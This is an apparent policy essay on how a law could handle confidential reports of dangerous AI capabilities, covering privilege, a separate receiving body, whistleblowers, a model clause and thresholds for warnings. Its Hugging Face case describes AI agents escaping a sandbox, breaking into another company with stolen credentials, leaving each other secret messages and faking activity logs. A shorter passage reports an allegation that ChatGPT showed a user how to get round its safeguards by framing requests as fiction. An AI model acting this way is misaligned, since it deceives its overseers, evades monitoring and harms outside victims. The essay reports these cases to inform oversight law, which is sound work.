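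The hard cases are documents that are partly report and partly something else. The 2022 law, as printed in the U.S. Code, covers the report and any record "created for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting" it. The law therefore protects an early draft, but not a memo that an executive wrote for the board and later attached to the report.

That wording works for cyber incidents, where the evidence usually exists before anyone thinks about reporting. It leaves a loophole when the evidence comes from a test, because a developer could run its most alarming tests "for the purpose of preparing a report" and argue that the logs are privileged too. An AI statute should therefore explicitly exclude test records from the privilege, whatever the reason for the test.

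The statute should also require developers to keep those records, since a right to demand logs is useless if the developer has not kept them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would penalise developers that fail to keep the records it requires. The statute could go further and let a judge open the report itself if the records behind it are missing.

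### Who can give up the protection

In a mediation between a builder and a homeowner, both have to agree before the privilege ends. A confidential report has only one speaker. If a developer confidentially reports that its model can shut down insulin pumps, the patients who use them have the most at stake but don't know the report exists.

The infrastructure programme leaves consent to the company that submitted the information. This is a reasonable starting point for a privilege meant to make developers candid, but it causes two problems.

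A developer could publish its reassuring reports and keep the others privileged. The Uniform Mediation Act addresses similar selective disclosure by letting the other side respond, but only when the disclosure harms someone in a legal proceeding. An AI rule would also have to cover statements to customers and investors. If a company advertises that "our report to the government found no serious danger", a customer harmed by relying on this claim should be able to use as much of the report as a fair response requires.

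A report may also contain instructions for an attack. The developer should be able to give up its own protection from lawsuits, but doing so should not release details that could help an attacker. This requires two separate rules, an evidence privilege that the developer controls and a duty to keep dangerous details secret that the receiving body controls.

Neither rule gives the patients a say, and it is hard to see how one could, because nobody can ask for their consent without telling them the secret. The infrastructure statute offers a partial substitute. It lets the government warn companies, whole industries or the public without the submitter's consent, as long as officials conceal the source and any sensitive business details. People at risk then depend on the government's power to warn them instead of on a share in the waiver. (The next section deals with when a warning should become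 compulsory.)

Two smaller provisions belong here, one on waiver and one on notice of subpoenas. A company that voluntarily gives an agency its lawyer's analysis will often lose lawyer-client privilege over it, so both the 2015 Act and the infrastructure statute provide that a submission waives no other protection. A developer can object to a subpoena only if it hears about it. The mediation drafters suggest that parties arrange notice by contract, but an AI statute could require the receiving body to give it.

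### Six audiences, six rules

The word "confidential" is too vague for a statute, because a report may need to reach one reader but not another. The table compares the two voluntary schemes with a possible rule for AI.

| Audience | 2015 Act | Infrastructure programme | Possible rule for AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil litigants | Cannot sue a company for sharing; no general bar on using the information as evidence | No direct use without the company's consent | No access to the report, full access to other evidence |
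| Public-records requesters | Officials must refuse | Exempt, including the company's identity | Officials must refuse |
| Rivals | Company may label the information proprietary | Warnings must conceal business secrets | Only what they need to check their own models |
| Other agencies | Prompt sharing for listed purposes | Use for the programme's protective purposes | Only officials who can reduce the danger |
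| Prosecutors | Listed offences, including fraud and espionage | Any crime | Crimes by other people, and lies in the report |
| Enforcement staff | No action against lawful activity | No direct use in a civil action | No access |

The 2015 Act has better wording for records requests than SB 53. It requires officials to withhold the information "without discretion", in the language of the U.S. Code, whereas SB 53's exemption only allows them to withhold it.

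The 2015 Act offers much weaker protection against litigants. Its immunity stops people from suing a company for sharing information, but it would not stop our hospital from using that information to prove that the developer had been negligent about something else.

Rivals are a special case because they might release a model with the same dangerous ability. They need to know what to test for, but not how the reporting company trained its model. The 2015 Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information, and AI developers that want to compare findings would need a similar exemption.

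Both federal schemes give prosecutors more access than an AI scheme should. Confirming a capability can itself be a crime. If prosecutors could use a truthful account of the test to convict the tester, the developer would skip the test or leave it out of the report. Prosecutors should still be able to use a report against someone who stole the model, or against a developer that lied in the report.

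### Limits on what the government may do with a report

Keeping a report from newspapers and litigants does little to protect a developer if the official who reads it can impose a fine or block a product. In the previous section's invented example, the developer faced an 80% chance that someone would use its report against it, and a thorough test was worth running only if that chance fell below 50%. Suppose that lawsuits accounted for 20 of the 80 percentage points and regulators for 60. A perfect courtroom privilege would reduce the risk only to 60%, so the developer would not run the test. A use limit that fully restrained the regulators would reduce it to 20%, which is below the threshold.

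No government could promise that a report will have no consequences. If an authority learns that a model about to go on sale can disable water-treatment plants, it has to be able to stop the sale. A use limit should therefore prevent the authority from using a report to impose punishment, but still let it act on the report to protect the public.

This distinction would not remove the fear that followed the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. The export controls took two products off the market for weeks, even though they were not a fine. ARI makes the broader claim that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for legislation, so it has reason to emphasise the faults of acting without legislation, but its remedy is sensible. Under its blueprint, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless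 the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. A developer could then at least predict how a restriction would come about and know how to contest it.

ARI's protection against punishment is less convincing. In its blueprint, ARI promises that no developer will be penalised "for a truthful disclosure alone", but the word "alone" leaves considerable room for penalties based partly on a disclosure. The same government would receive the filings and impose the penalties, and it could use findings from a filing in deciding whether the developer had complied with its own safety framework.

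The 2015 Act has a similar gap. It bars federal, state and local governments from using shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", so it doesn't protect a company whose disclosure reveals a violation. For AI, the bar should cover everything the developer truthfully reports, because its lawyers often won't know in advance whether a past decision was lawful. The developer still wouldn't have immunity, because a regulator that found the violation through an inspection or a whistleblower could punish it.

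The 2015 Act's exception allowing shared information to inform new cybersecurity regulations is worth copying. It lets officials who learn something important write a general rule about it, even though they cannot use the information to punish the company that shared it.

The hardest question is indirect use. An enforcement lawyer who reads a report can then demand the test logs and truthfully say that the case rests on the logs. A strict rule would make the government prove that it found every piece of evidence independently, but developers could exploit this by reporting all their misconduct so that any later case looked tainted. A looser rule would make the use limit largely ineffective. It seems better to stop the enforcement lawyer from reading the report at all, and this is the main argument for a separate receiving body.

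### A separate receiving body

A mediator has no power over the parties. The AI equivalent is a body that receives reports but cannot license, restrict or fine developers, just as NASA collects pilots' reports but cannot suspend their licences.

CAISI, the federal institute that tests AI models, seems well suited to receive the reports because it has the expertise and no enforcement role. But it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The Secretary of Commerce oversees both, so the statute would have to bar the Secretary from demanding to see reports. Otherwise, the Secretary could end the separation at any time.

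Congress addressed this problem in the 2015 Act, which made the Department of Homeland Security the main entry point for shared information. The President may set up a second one elsewhere, but not in the Department of Defense or the National Security Agency. This restriction applies only to who runs the entry point, so the information can still reach other agencies afterwards.

A mediator can be indifferent to who gets the better of a settlement, but a receiving body must care whether people get hurt, however well it is separated from the enforcement staff. Developers can reasonably expect it to be independent of those staff, but not impartial between developers and the public.

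The obvious objection is that separation delays action. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has already released can disable water-treatment plants. A regulator with full powers could read the report and order the model's withdrawal within hours. A receiving body would first have to persuade another agency to act, and that agency's experts would know nothing about the case.

Deadlines can shorten the delay. Under the 2022 law, the agency that receives a cyber incident report must make the information available to other appropriate agencies within 24 hours. The 2015 Act requires automatic sharing in real time. But if everyone receives the report within a day, the enforcement staff will too, and the separation will have achieved nothing.

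The recipients therefore matter more than the deadline. Officials who help water companies defend themselves could receive the report at once. One named official outside the enforcement staff could have the power to halt a model, and would see the report only if the danger were serious enough. This arrangement is still slower than a single regulator, and the receiving body might misjudge which reports are urgent.

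The delay matters more if the model is already public. While a model is unreleased and secure, the developer can keep it switched off as officials confer. Once it has been released, a night's delay could do great harm, so the statute should let the receiving body alert the named official immediately. With that provision, separation seems worth the delay.

### Employees who think the report is wrong

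A receiving body knows only what the developer chooses to tell it. The developer's own staff are the people most likely to notice an omission, and a badly drafted secrecy rule could silence them. Managers might tell a worried engineer that a finding is now part of a confidential report and that discussing it would be illegal.

Current law protects such an engineer only in part. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection. That section covers employees who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company. But a company may break no law by releasing a model that its own tests show can be coaxed into helping someone make a biological weapon. If it breaks none, the section would not protect an employee who alerted the government.

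SB 53 partly fills the gap for staff at frontier developers. It protects disclosures about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found such a danger while building a billing system might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Illinois has a broader general statute, which protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety.

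A legal duty to report findings would itself give employees more protection, because a developer that hid a finding would be breaking the law and section 1102.5 would apply. A federal rule that lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation would also apply. Neither would help an employee whose company had filed a proper report that officials then ignored, so an AI statute needs its own protection for that employee.

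The protection must also override contracts. In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised to drop the terms, but the Institute points out that the law that allowed them has not changed. The Institute also warns against protecting every kind of disclosure, because an employee who published the details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Protected disclosures should go to officials who can keep the dangerous parts secret.

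Both voluntary schemes allow some disclosures. The 2015 Act preserves otherwise lawful ones, including reports of suspected crime, under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. Under the infrastructure statute, officials who leak protected information face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job, but federal employees keep the right to blow the whistle using information obtained independently. Staff of an AI receiving body would need a similar right in case their own managers suppressed a report.

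### A model clause

The wording below is a starting point and leaves out definitions. A note follows each subsection.

1. *No one may obtain a confidential report through legal process or use it as evidence in a civil or administrative proceeding. The same applies to records created solely to prepare it. This protection continues if the section expires.* "Solely" comes from the 2022 law. The last sentence matters if the privilege is temporary.
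2. *Test records, and other evidence that exists apart from the report, remain open to discovery whatever their purpose. The developer must keep test records for ten years. If it does not, a judge may open the report.* This adapts section 4(c) of the Uniform Mediation Act and closes the gap for tests run in order to report.
3. *The developer may waive subsection 1 in writing. If it describes a report to its own advantage, a person harmed by that description may use as much of the report as a fair reply requires. Neither rule releases details that the receiving body has classed as dangerous.* The developer controls its own legal protection but not the public's safety.
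4. *The receiving body must withhold the report from the public and may share it only with officials who can reduce the danger. It may warn people at risk without the developer's consent.* A warning can leave out the method and the developer's name.
5. *No agency may use a report to penalise the developer for anything it truthfully describes. An agency may use it to prevent serious harm, but an order restricting a model lapses after 72 hours unless the agency asks a court to extend it.* Other evidence can still support a penalty.
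6. *The receiving body may not license, restrict or penalise developers. Enforcement staff may not read reports. One named official outside that staff may read a report to decide on an order under subsection 5.* Without this, subsection 5 would be very hard to police.
7. *Subsections 1 and 5 do not protect a report that the developer knows to be false or misleading.* A prosecutor can therefore use the report to prove the lie.
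8. *Nothing in this section, and no contract, prevents an employee from telling the receiving body, a law enforcement agency or Congress about a danger in good faith. No employer may punish an employee for doing so.* It covers all employees, including the receiving body's own.

Suppose the developer in the hospital case expects to be sued. Its lawyers send the receiving body 40,000 pages labelled "confidential report". The pages contain six months of test logs, the minutes of a board meeting, and messages in which engineers warned in March about the model to their managers. The company then refuses to give any of this material to the hospital and forbids the engineers to discuss the tests any further.

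Under subsection 2, the hospital gets the logs, the minutes and the messages, because they exist apart from the report. The engineers can testify about what they saw, and subsection 8 lets them go to the authorities if they think the report left something out. Only the lawyers' covering letter stays privileged.

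## Setting the threshold for compelled disclosure

The model clause allows the receiving body to warn people at risk but does not require it to. A legislature that wants to compel warnings in the most serious cases must define those cases. The comparison with mediation is weakest here, because a threat comes from someone who intends harm, while a capability finding may involve no one who does.

### What a rule about intent catches and misses

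AI companies already apply a rule about intent when they decide whether to report a user to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag worrying conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a small number get a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

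The rule works best when someone states a plan outright. In spring 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked that the woman was safe and arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today.

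The same rule failed in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in February 2026. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's posts about gun violence in June 2025 and that about a dozen employees reviewed them. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. The reviewers decided that the posts did not meet the company's standard at the time, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist, 2026).

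Later in February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had already loosened its criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time, and she wrote that it would refer the account if it discovered it today. But the company knew what had happened, so her statement doesn't show how well the new criteria pick out dangerous people among the many who write about violence. The number of referrals doesn't show this either, because OpenAI has not yet said how many involved a real danger. Geist argues for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

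Even loose criteria depend on what people type. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays an allegation in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. Mother Jones did not describe its sources. If the account is right, the shooter's requests hid what reviewers were looking for. Reviewers also have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

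Better criteria and more reviewers would catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but they would not help with capability findings. When a developer's staff discover that a model can help alter a virus, there is no suspicious user or conversation to flag.

Conversely, a rule about capabilities would have missed the Florida case, because stalking and killing someone does not require an advanced AI model. A legislature therefore needs both rules and should keep them separate. A referral to the police names a person who may be innocent, so it raises privacy questions that a report about a model's test results mostly does not.

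### Five questions about a capability

The federal balancing test for agency mediations is a better starting point than the threat exception because it doesn't depend on anyone's intent, but it gives a judge little help in measuring the danger. A test for AI could ask five questions:

| Factor | Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm could the capability cause? | The developer, with outside experts |
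| Likelihood | How likely is it that someone will misuse the model, or that the model will do the harm without being asked? | The receiving body, with intelligence agencies |
| Imminence | How soon could the harm happen? | Both |
| Added help | How much does the model add to what people can already do with existing tools? | The developer, through testing |
| Ability to act | Could the people who received a warning reduce the harm? | The receiving body, after asking those who run the systems at risk |

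Added help stops the rule from covering every model that knows something dangerous. A model that explains how to grow a common bacterium adds little, because a textbook explains it too. A model that looks at a photograph of a failed experiment and tells a novice what went wrong may add a great deal. A developer can measure the difference by giving two groups the same harmless but similar task. If 5 out of 50 people succeed with an ordinary search engine and 20 out of 50 succeed with the model, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. (Volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than terrorists, or more competent, so the figure is only a guide.)

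The case for warning people becomes stronger once a rival releases an equally capable model to the public. The first developer's model then adds little to what is already available, so secrecy protects less and a warning reveals less that is new.

Imminence should mainly decide how fast a warning goes out, as it already does for incident reports under SB 53. When a danger is distant, there is time to look for a fix that doesn't require an announcement. Waiting also does less harm in that case, and it lets officials keep the option of disclosing later, since they can't take back a warning once they issue it.

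The last factor matters most, although it has no counterpart in the threat exception. In the earlier example, a model could get orders for dangerous DNA past the manufacturers' screening, and the manufacturers could fix the screening. If the same model could design a virus that had no vaccine or treatment, a public announcement might frighten people and help almost nobody except an attacker.

### When a warning does more harm than good

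An invented example shows how the five questions fit together. A developer reports that its model can take over a type of controller that many chemical plants use. A successful attack would cause $10 billion of harm. The receiving body estimates that the model raises the chance of such an attack by 2 percentage points. The added expected harm is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million.

The receiving body is considering warning every company that runs these plants. The companies could then disconnect the controllers from the internet, which would prevent half of the expected harm, a benefit of $100 million. But thousands of people would hear about the weakness, and some of them would talk, which would raise the chance of misuse by 0.3 percentage points, at a cost of $30 million. Other developers would also notice that the content of a confidential report had been shared, and would hold back findings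 worth $20 million to the public. The benefit of $100 million exceeds the total cost of $50 million, so the receiving body should give the warning.

Now suppose the plants can't operate with the controllers disconnected, and replacing them will take years. The companies can only watch their networks more closely, which prevents a tenth of the expected harm, or $20 million. The costs are still $50 million, so the warning would leave the public worse off.

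In general, a warning is justified if

*e* × *p* × *H* > *d* × *H* + *R*,

where *H* is the harm from misuse, *p* the chance of it, *e* the share of the expected harm that the warning prevents, *d* the amount by which the warning raises the chance of misuse, and *R* the value of the reports it deters.

A threshold based on severity alone, which would compel disclosure of any finding above some level of harm, fails because *H* appears on both sides of the formula. A more destructive capability makes a useful warning more valuable, but it also makes a warning that leaks dangerous information more harmful. The table repeats the two cases and then shows them with ten times the harm.

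| Harm from misuse | Share prevented | Benefit of warning | Cost of extra misuse | Cost of deterred reports | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Half | $100 million | $30 million | $20 million | +$50 million |
| $10 billion | A tenth | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million | −$30 million |
| $100 billion | Half | $1 billion | $300 million | $20 million | +$680 million |
| $100 billion | A tenth | $200 million | $300 million | $20 million | −$120 million |

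When the warning prevents only a tenth of the harm, no level of severity can justify it, and it does the most damage in the worst catastrophes. A government may reasonably give extra weight to outcomes that kill thousands of people, but it has to give that weight both to the ones the warning can prevent and to the ones it can cause.

Severity still matters because the harm a warning prevents must outweigh the loss of future reports from developers who no longer trust the system. If the warning prevents half of the expected harm and the other figures stay the same, it is worthwhile only when the harm from misuse exceeds about $2.9 billion.

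Nobody will know these numbers in a real case. *R* is the most speculative, because it depends on how a few companies react to something they may hear about only in part. But the receiving body often won't need exact figures. In the first case, the answer would change only if the deterred reports were worth more than $70 million, three and a half times the estimate. The officials do need to judge whether the warning will help defenders more than attackers, and engineers who know the controllers can help them do so.

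They can also change the warning. Suppose that, in the second case, the receiving body tells only the heads of security at the largest plants which controllers to watch, and doesn't mention AI. If this raises the chance of misuse by 0.05 points instead of 0.3, and deters reports worth only $5 million, the costs fall to $10 million. The narrower warning is justified if it still prevents $20 million of harm. The test therefore applies to each possible warning, not to the finding as a whole. A finding that is too dangerous to announce publicly may still have to be disclosed to the heads of security.

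### Why developers should report well below that level

A report to the receiving body is itself a disclosure, only a very small one. In the chemical-plant case, telling a few vetted officials might raise the chance of misuse by 0.01 points, which costs $1 million, and it might take another $500,000 to write the report and study it. Reporting is then worthwhile if it helps the government prevent even 0.75% of the expected harm. The wider warning has to prevent 25%. A reporting threshold at the same level as the disclosure threshold would throw away most of the cases in which quiet preparation would help. (If the receiving body's own computers are easy to break into, the first figure is much too low.)

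The developer also can't answer all five questions. It knows what its model did in a test, but it probably doesn't know whether criminals are looking for that ability, whether a rival has it too, or how long chemical plants take to replace a controller. The reporting threshold should therefore depend only on severity and added help, and the receiving body can work out the answers to the other three questions.

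Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reaches a similar conclusion about a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, with "a significant buffer" between the capabilities they must report and those that would halt development. She adds that the project should set its reporting thresholds very conservatively while the science of testing models is still young. The project's staff and leaders belong to one organisation and have less to fear from each other than a company has to fear from a government, but her reasoning about uncertain tests applies equally to private developers.

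The buffer also helps settle which of OpenAI's two successive judgements about Astra, "cannot rule out" or "meets", should start the clock. If a false alarm does little harm, "cannot rule out" is enough for a report. Onward disclosure needs stronger evidence, because a false alarm at that stage could shut down chemical plants needlessly and make people less willing to believe the next one.

Too low a threshold would overwhelm the receiving body with trivial reports. Mandatory reporting of child abuse in Western Australia, for example, produced many reports for each confirmed case. The danger is smaller for AI because only a few companies would report. A dozen unnecessary reports a year would waste some experts' time, but a single missing report could do much more harm.

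### The attack on HAWK

HAWK produces digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or a website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as the designers intended.

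The announcement contained two findings, and the thresholds apply to them differently. One was the flaw in HAWK. No working system used the scheme, so an attacker who read about the flaw had nothing to attack. A warning could also prevent nearly all the harm, because the designers could lengthen the keys or withdraw the scheme before anyone relied on it. So *d* is close to zero and *e* is close to one, which favours disclosure even if the chance of eventual misuse is small. But the danger would begin only if HAWK were adopted, so a receiving body would have had to make sure that the designers and the competition's organisers knew before then, and could have allowed them months to check the result. Compulsion proved unnecessary, because Anthropic told the designers in June and the competition's public mailing list in July.

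The other finding was that Mythos Preview could find mathematical flaws that specialists had missed. Other algorithms of the same general kind protect systems that billions of people use, so severity and added help alone are enough to require a confidential report. A rule that counted only damage to existing systems would not have required one, because HAWK was not protecting any. Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its results anyway. It also wrote that researchers should consider how to react if a model broke a cryptographic system already in use, and its undisclosed findings later in the year made that question urgent.

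### The intrusion into Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the second case, which involved a real victim. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

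Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". A rule based on intent would treat these two identical intrusions differently. OpenAI's staff had asked the models to hack, but not to attack another company, so no human had planned the intrusion and the rule would not cover it.

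California's SB 53 apparently did not cover the intrusion either. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, a Mission Local article, that a deputy director of the state's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". This is hard to dispute for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which require an injury, a death or a catastrophe on the scale of $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any of these.

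The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, is less clear. SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and this test measured hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED describes when it writes that the law excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An investigation by the research group METR found that the agents (copies of the models working on their own) had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. That sounds much like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. METR's findings came out in late August, after the hearing, so the state official may not have known about them. To qualify, the deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute at length.

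A capability-based rule would avoid the argument. Models that can find an unknown flaw, escape from an isolated network and break into an outside company meet any sensible reporting threshold, even if they deceive no one and no one gets hurt. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. If that activity suggested that the models could escape, a duty to report would have begun weeks before the attack. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, because the investigators agreed not to examine how OpenAI had responded to what it knew.

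The case for onward disclosure is just as strong, even though the harm was far below $1 billion. An attack already under way has a probability of 100%. Telling the victim gives attackers nothing, so *d* is zero. If the warning would stop half of the damage, and deter future reports worth $20 million as before, it is justified once the damage exceeds $40 million. For the earlier warning to chemical plants, the damage had to exceed about $2.9 billion, so a single dollar threshold can't suit both cases. A private call to one company would probably also deter far fewer reports than a warning to an industry, which would lower the $40 million threshold further.

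No disclosure rule could have made OpenAI warn Hugging Face about an attack that OpenAI hadn't noticed. A report before OpenAI ran a hacking test with the filters off might have helped more, because the receiving body could have asked whether the isolated network was strong enough. OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. The same month, it called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

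### Fixed numbers or case-by-case judgement

SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fixed numbers let a company know in advance where it stands, and they leave officials little room to favour one developer over another. They suit incidents quite well, because people can count the deaths and add up the losses afterwards. They are harder to apply to a capability that has not yet caused any harm. A developer can only guess whether its model might contribute to 40 deaths or 60, and its lawyers will encourage it to choose the estimate below the threshold.

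A legislature could base the threshold on test scores instead, for example by requiring a report from any developer whose model solves half the tasks in a named set of hacking problems. Scores at least describe the model itself, but tests go out of date quickly, and Astra has already reached the maximum score on ExploitBench. Companies have also struggled to set thresholds. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, xAI was the only developer whose framework named the tests it would use, and in September 2025 the company still had not decided which scores would require a response.

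Case-by-case balancing can consider all five factors, but a developer can't predict the result. The Uniform Mediation Act's closed-hearing test has the same drawback.

The two thresholds need different treatment because different people apply them and their mistakes have different costs. A developer deciding whether to report has to decide quickly, has an interest in the answer, and does little damage if it reports too much. It should have a list. The receiving body has experts and no product to sell, and a bad warning can't be undone, so it should weigh each case. Two further subsections of the model clause could say this:

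9. *A developer must report to the receiving body when it cannot rule out that one of its models has a listed capability and gives materially more help than publicly available tools. The receiving body must publish the list and revise it at least once a year.*
10. *The receiving body must warn those who can reduce a danger if it judges that the warning would prevent clearly more harm than it would cause. It must count the help the warning gives to attackers and the reports it may deter. If it decides not to warn, it must record its reasons and reconsider when the facts change.*

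The list might include the ability to:

- find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help;
- help people with ordinary scientific training to make or alter a dangerous pathogen;
- escape from an isolated test environment;
- find a serious weakness in a cryptographic algorithm that experts consider sound.

The last two items would have covered the Hugging Face and HAWK cases, but such items are easy to write after the event. The next unexpected capability may not be on the list, so the list should end with a general item for any other comparably dangerous capability. That item brings back some of the uncertainty, and a developer that makes an honest mistake about it should not face a fine.

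Subsection 10 also leaves the receiving body a lot of discretion. Officials who fear blame for a leak could always find that a warning would do slightly more harm than good. The reasons are put in writing so that an inspector or a congressional committee with the right clearance can check them later. In cases like Hugging Face, where an identified victim can act and the warning would give attackers no information, the statute could require the warning.

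### Findings that land just below the line

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it. Suppose developers must report any model that scores 50 or higher on a hacking test. One developer's model scores 52. The developer decides that the testers gave the model too much help, runs the test again with fewer tools and records 48. The authority receives no report, although nobody has lied.

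Under SB 53 as it stands, probably nobody would notice. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

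Setting the reporting threshold well below the warning threshold makes score manipulation less dangerous. If reporting starts at 30 and a score of about 50 would call for a warning, a developer that lowers a 52 to a 48 still has to report. To avoid reporting, it would have to lower the score by more than 20 points, which is much harder to explain to its own engineers. Some developers will still lower a 31 to a 29, but the models they hide this way will be less dangerous.

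The words "cannot rule out" also make it harder to avoid the duty through shallow testing. If the duty began only when a model *met* a threshold, a developer could often avoid it by running a shallow test, which would rarely show that the threshold had been met. Under subsection 9, a developer that has hardly tested its model has not ruled anything out and must say so. A developer could still claim that a weak test was conclusive, so the receiving body would have to publish the minimum testing needed to rule out each capability on the list.

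Some reports should be required regardless of grade. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff report at regular intervals, each time they scale a model up by a set amount, and whenever a listed capability appears. Developers' own rules offer a precedent. When she wrote, OpenAI's called for new tests at every doubling of *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If developers had to send every score from those tests to the receiving body, its experts could do the grading themselves. They would also see if a model that had been improving steadily suddenly stopped at 48.

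Legal protection for the report also reduces the temptation to cheat, but none of these measures would stop a company determined to do it. To prevent that, the government needs to be able to rerun the tests. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the weakness of leaving this to the company. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the intrusion, but according to Mission Local it limited them to an 18-day period that began on 26 June, well after it had first noticed something wrong. Government testers would need the power to choose the model, the period and the test.

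## Handling a report from discovery to warning

A threshold determines which findings a developer has to report. A legislature also has to decide who handles each step after that and how long they have, because a warning protects nobody until someone reads it. Two proposals from 2024 describe much of the procedure, and several from 2026 add deadlines and named recipients.

### Two proposals from 2024

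O’Brien and colleagues divide the work among three roles. *Finders* discover a capability. They are usually the developer's own testers, but can be contractors, outside researchers or government staff. A *coordinator*, ideally in the government, collects the reports and passes the important ones to *defenders*, the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. Each type of danger has a lead agency with a working group, so a report about nuclear weapons might go to a group led by the Department of Energy. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives go up to the President and the National Security Council.

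The proposal estimates that the coordinator would receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies at first, and would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year. It lists four agencies that could host the coordinator. One is the government's AI testing institute, partly because it is not a regulator. Another is the bureau that administers export controls, which has enforcement powers, so the proposal does not require a recipient without them.

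They leave the thresholds to a future standard, and warn that one person might call a capability "high" risk if it could kill 10 people, while another might reserve the word for 1,000. They want companies to be able to report without risking penalties or leaked trade secrets, but leave the coordinator to work out the legal mechanisms with the White House, other agencies and Congress. They also want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public learns of a capability, but that aim doesn't determine when the secrecy should end.

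*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who should receive which information. Only the government would learn how a developer trains its models. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but a developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own. Reports might omit the company's name for rivals but would include it for trusted government recipients.

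Rivals and experts seem too wide an audience for the most dangerous findings. Kolt and colleagues would share cyber evidence with them, including evidence that a model can compromise cryptographic systems, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Reciprocal sharing would work better for test methods and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues also don't settle whether a date or a level of risk should trigger a report, or how far the liability protection they recommend should extend.

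### What the 2026 proposals add

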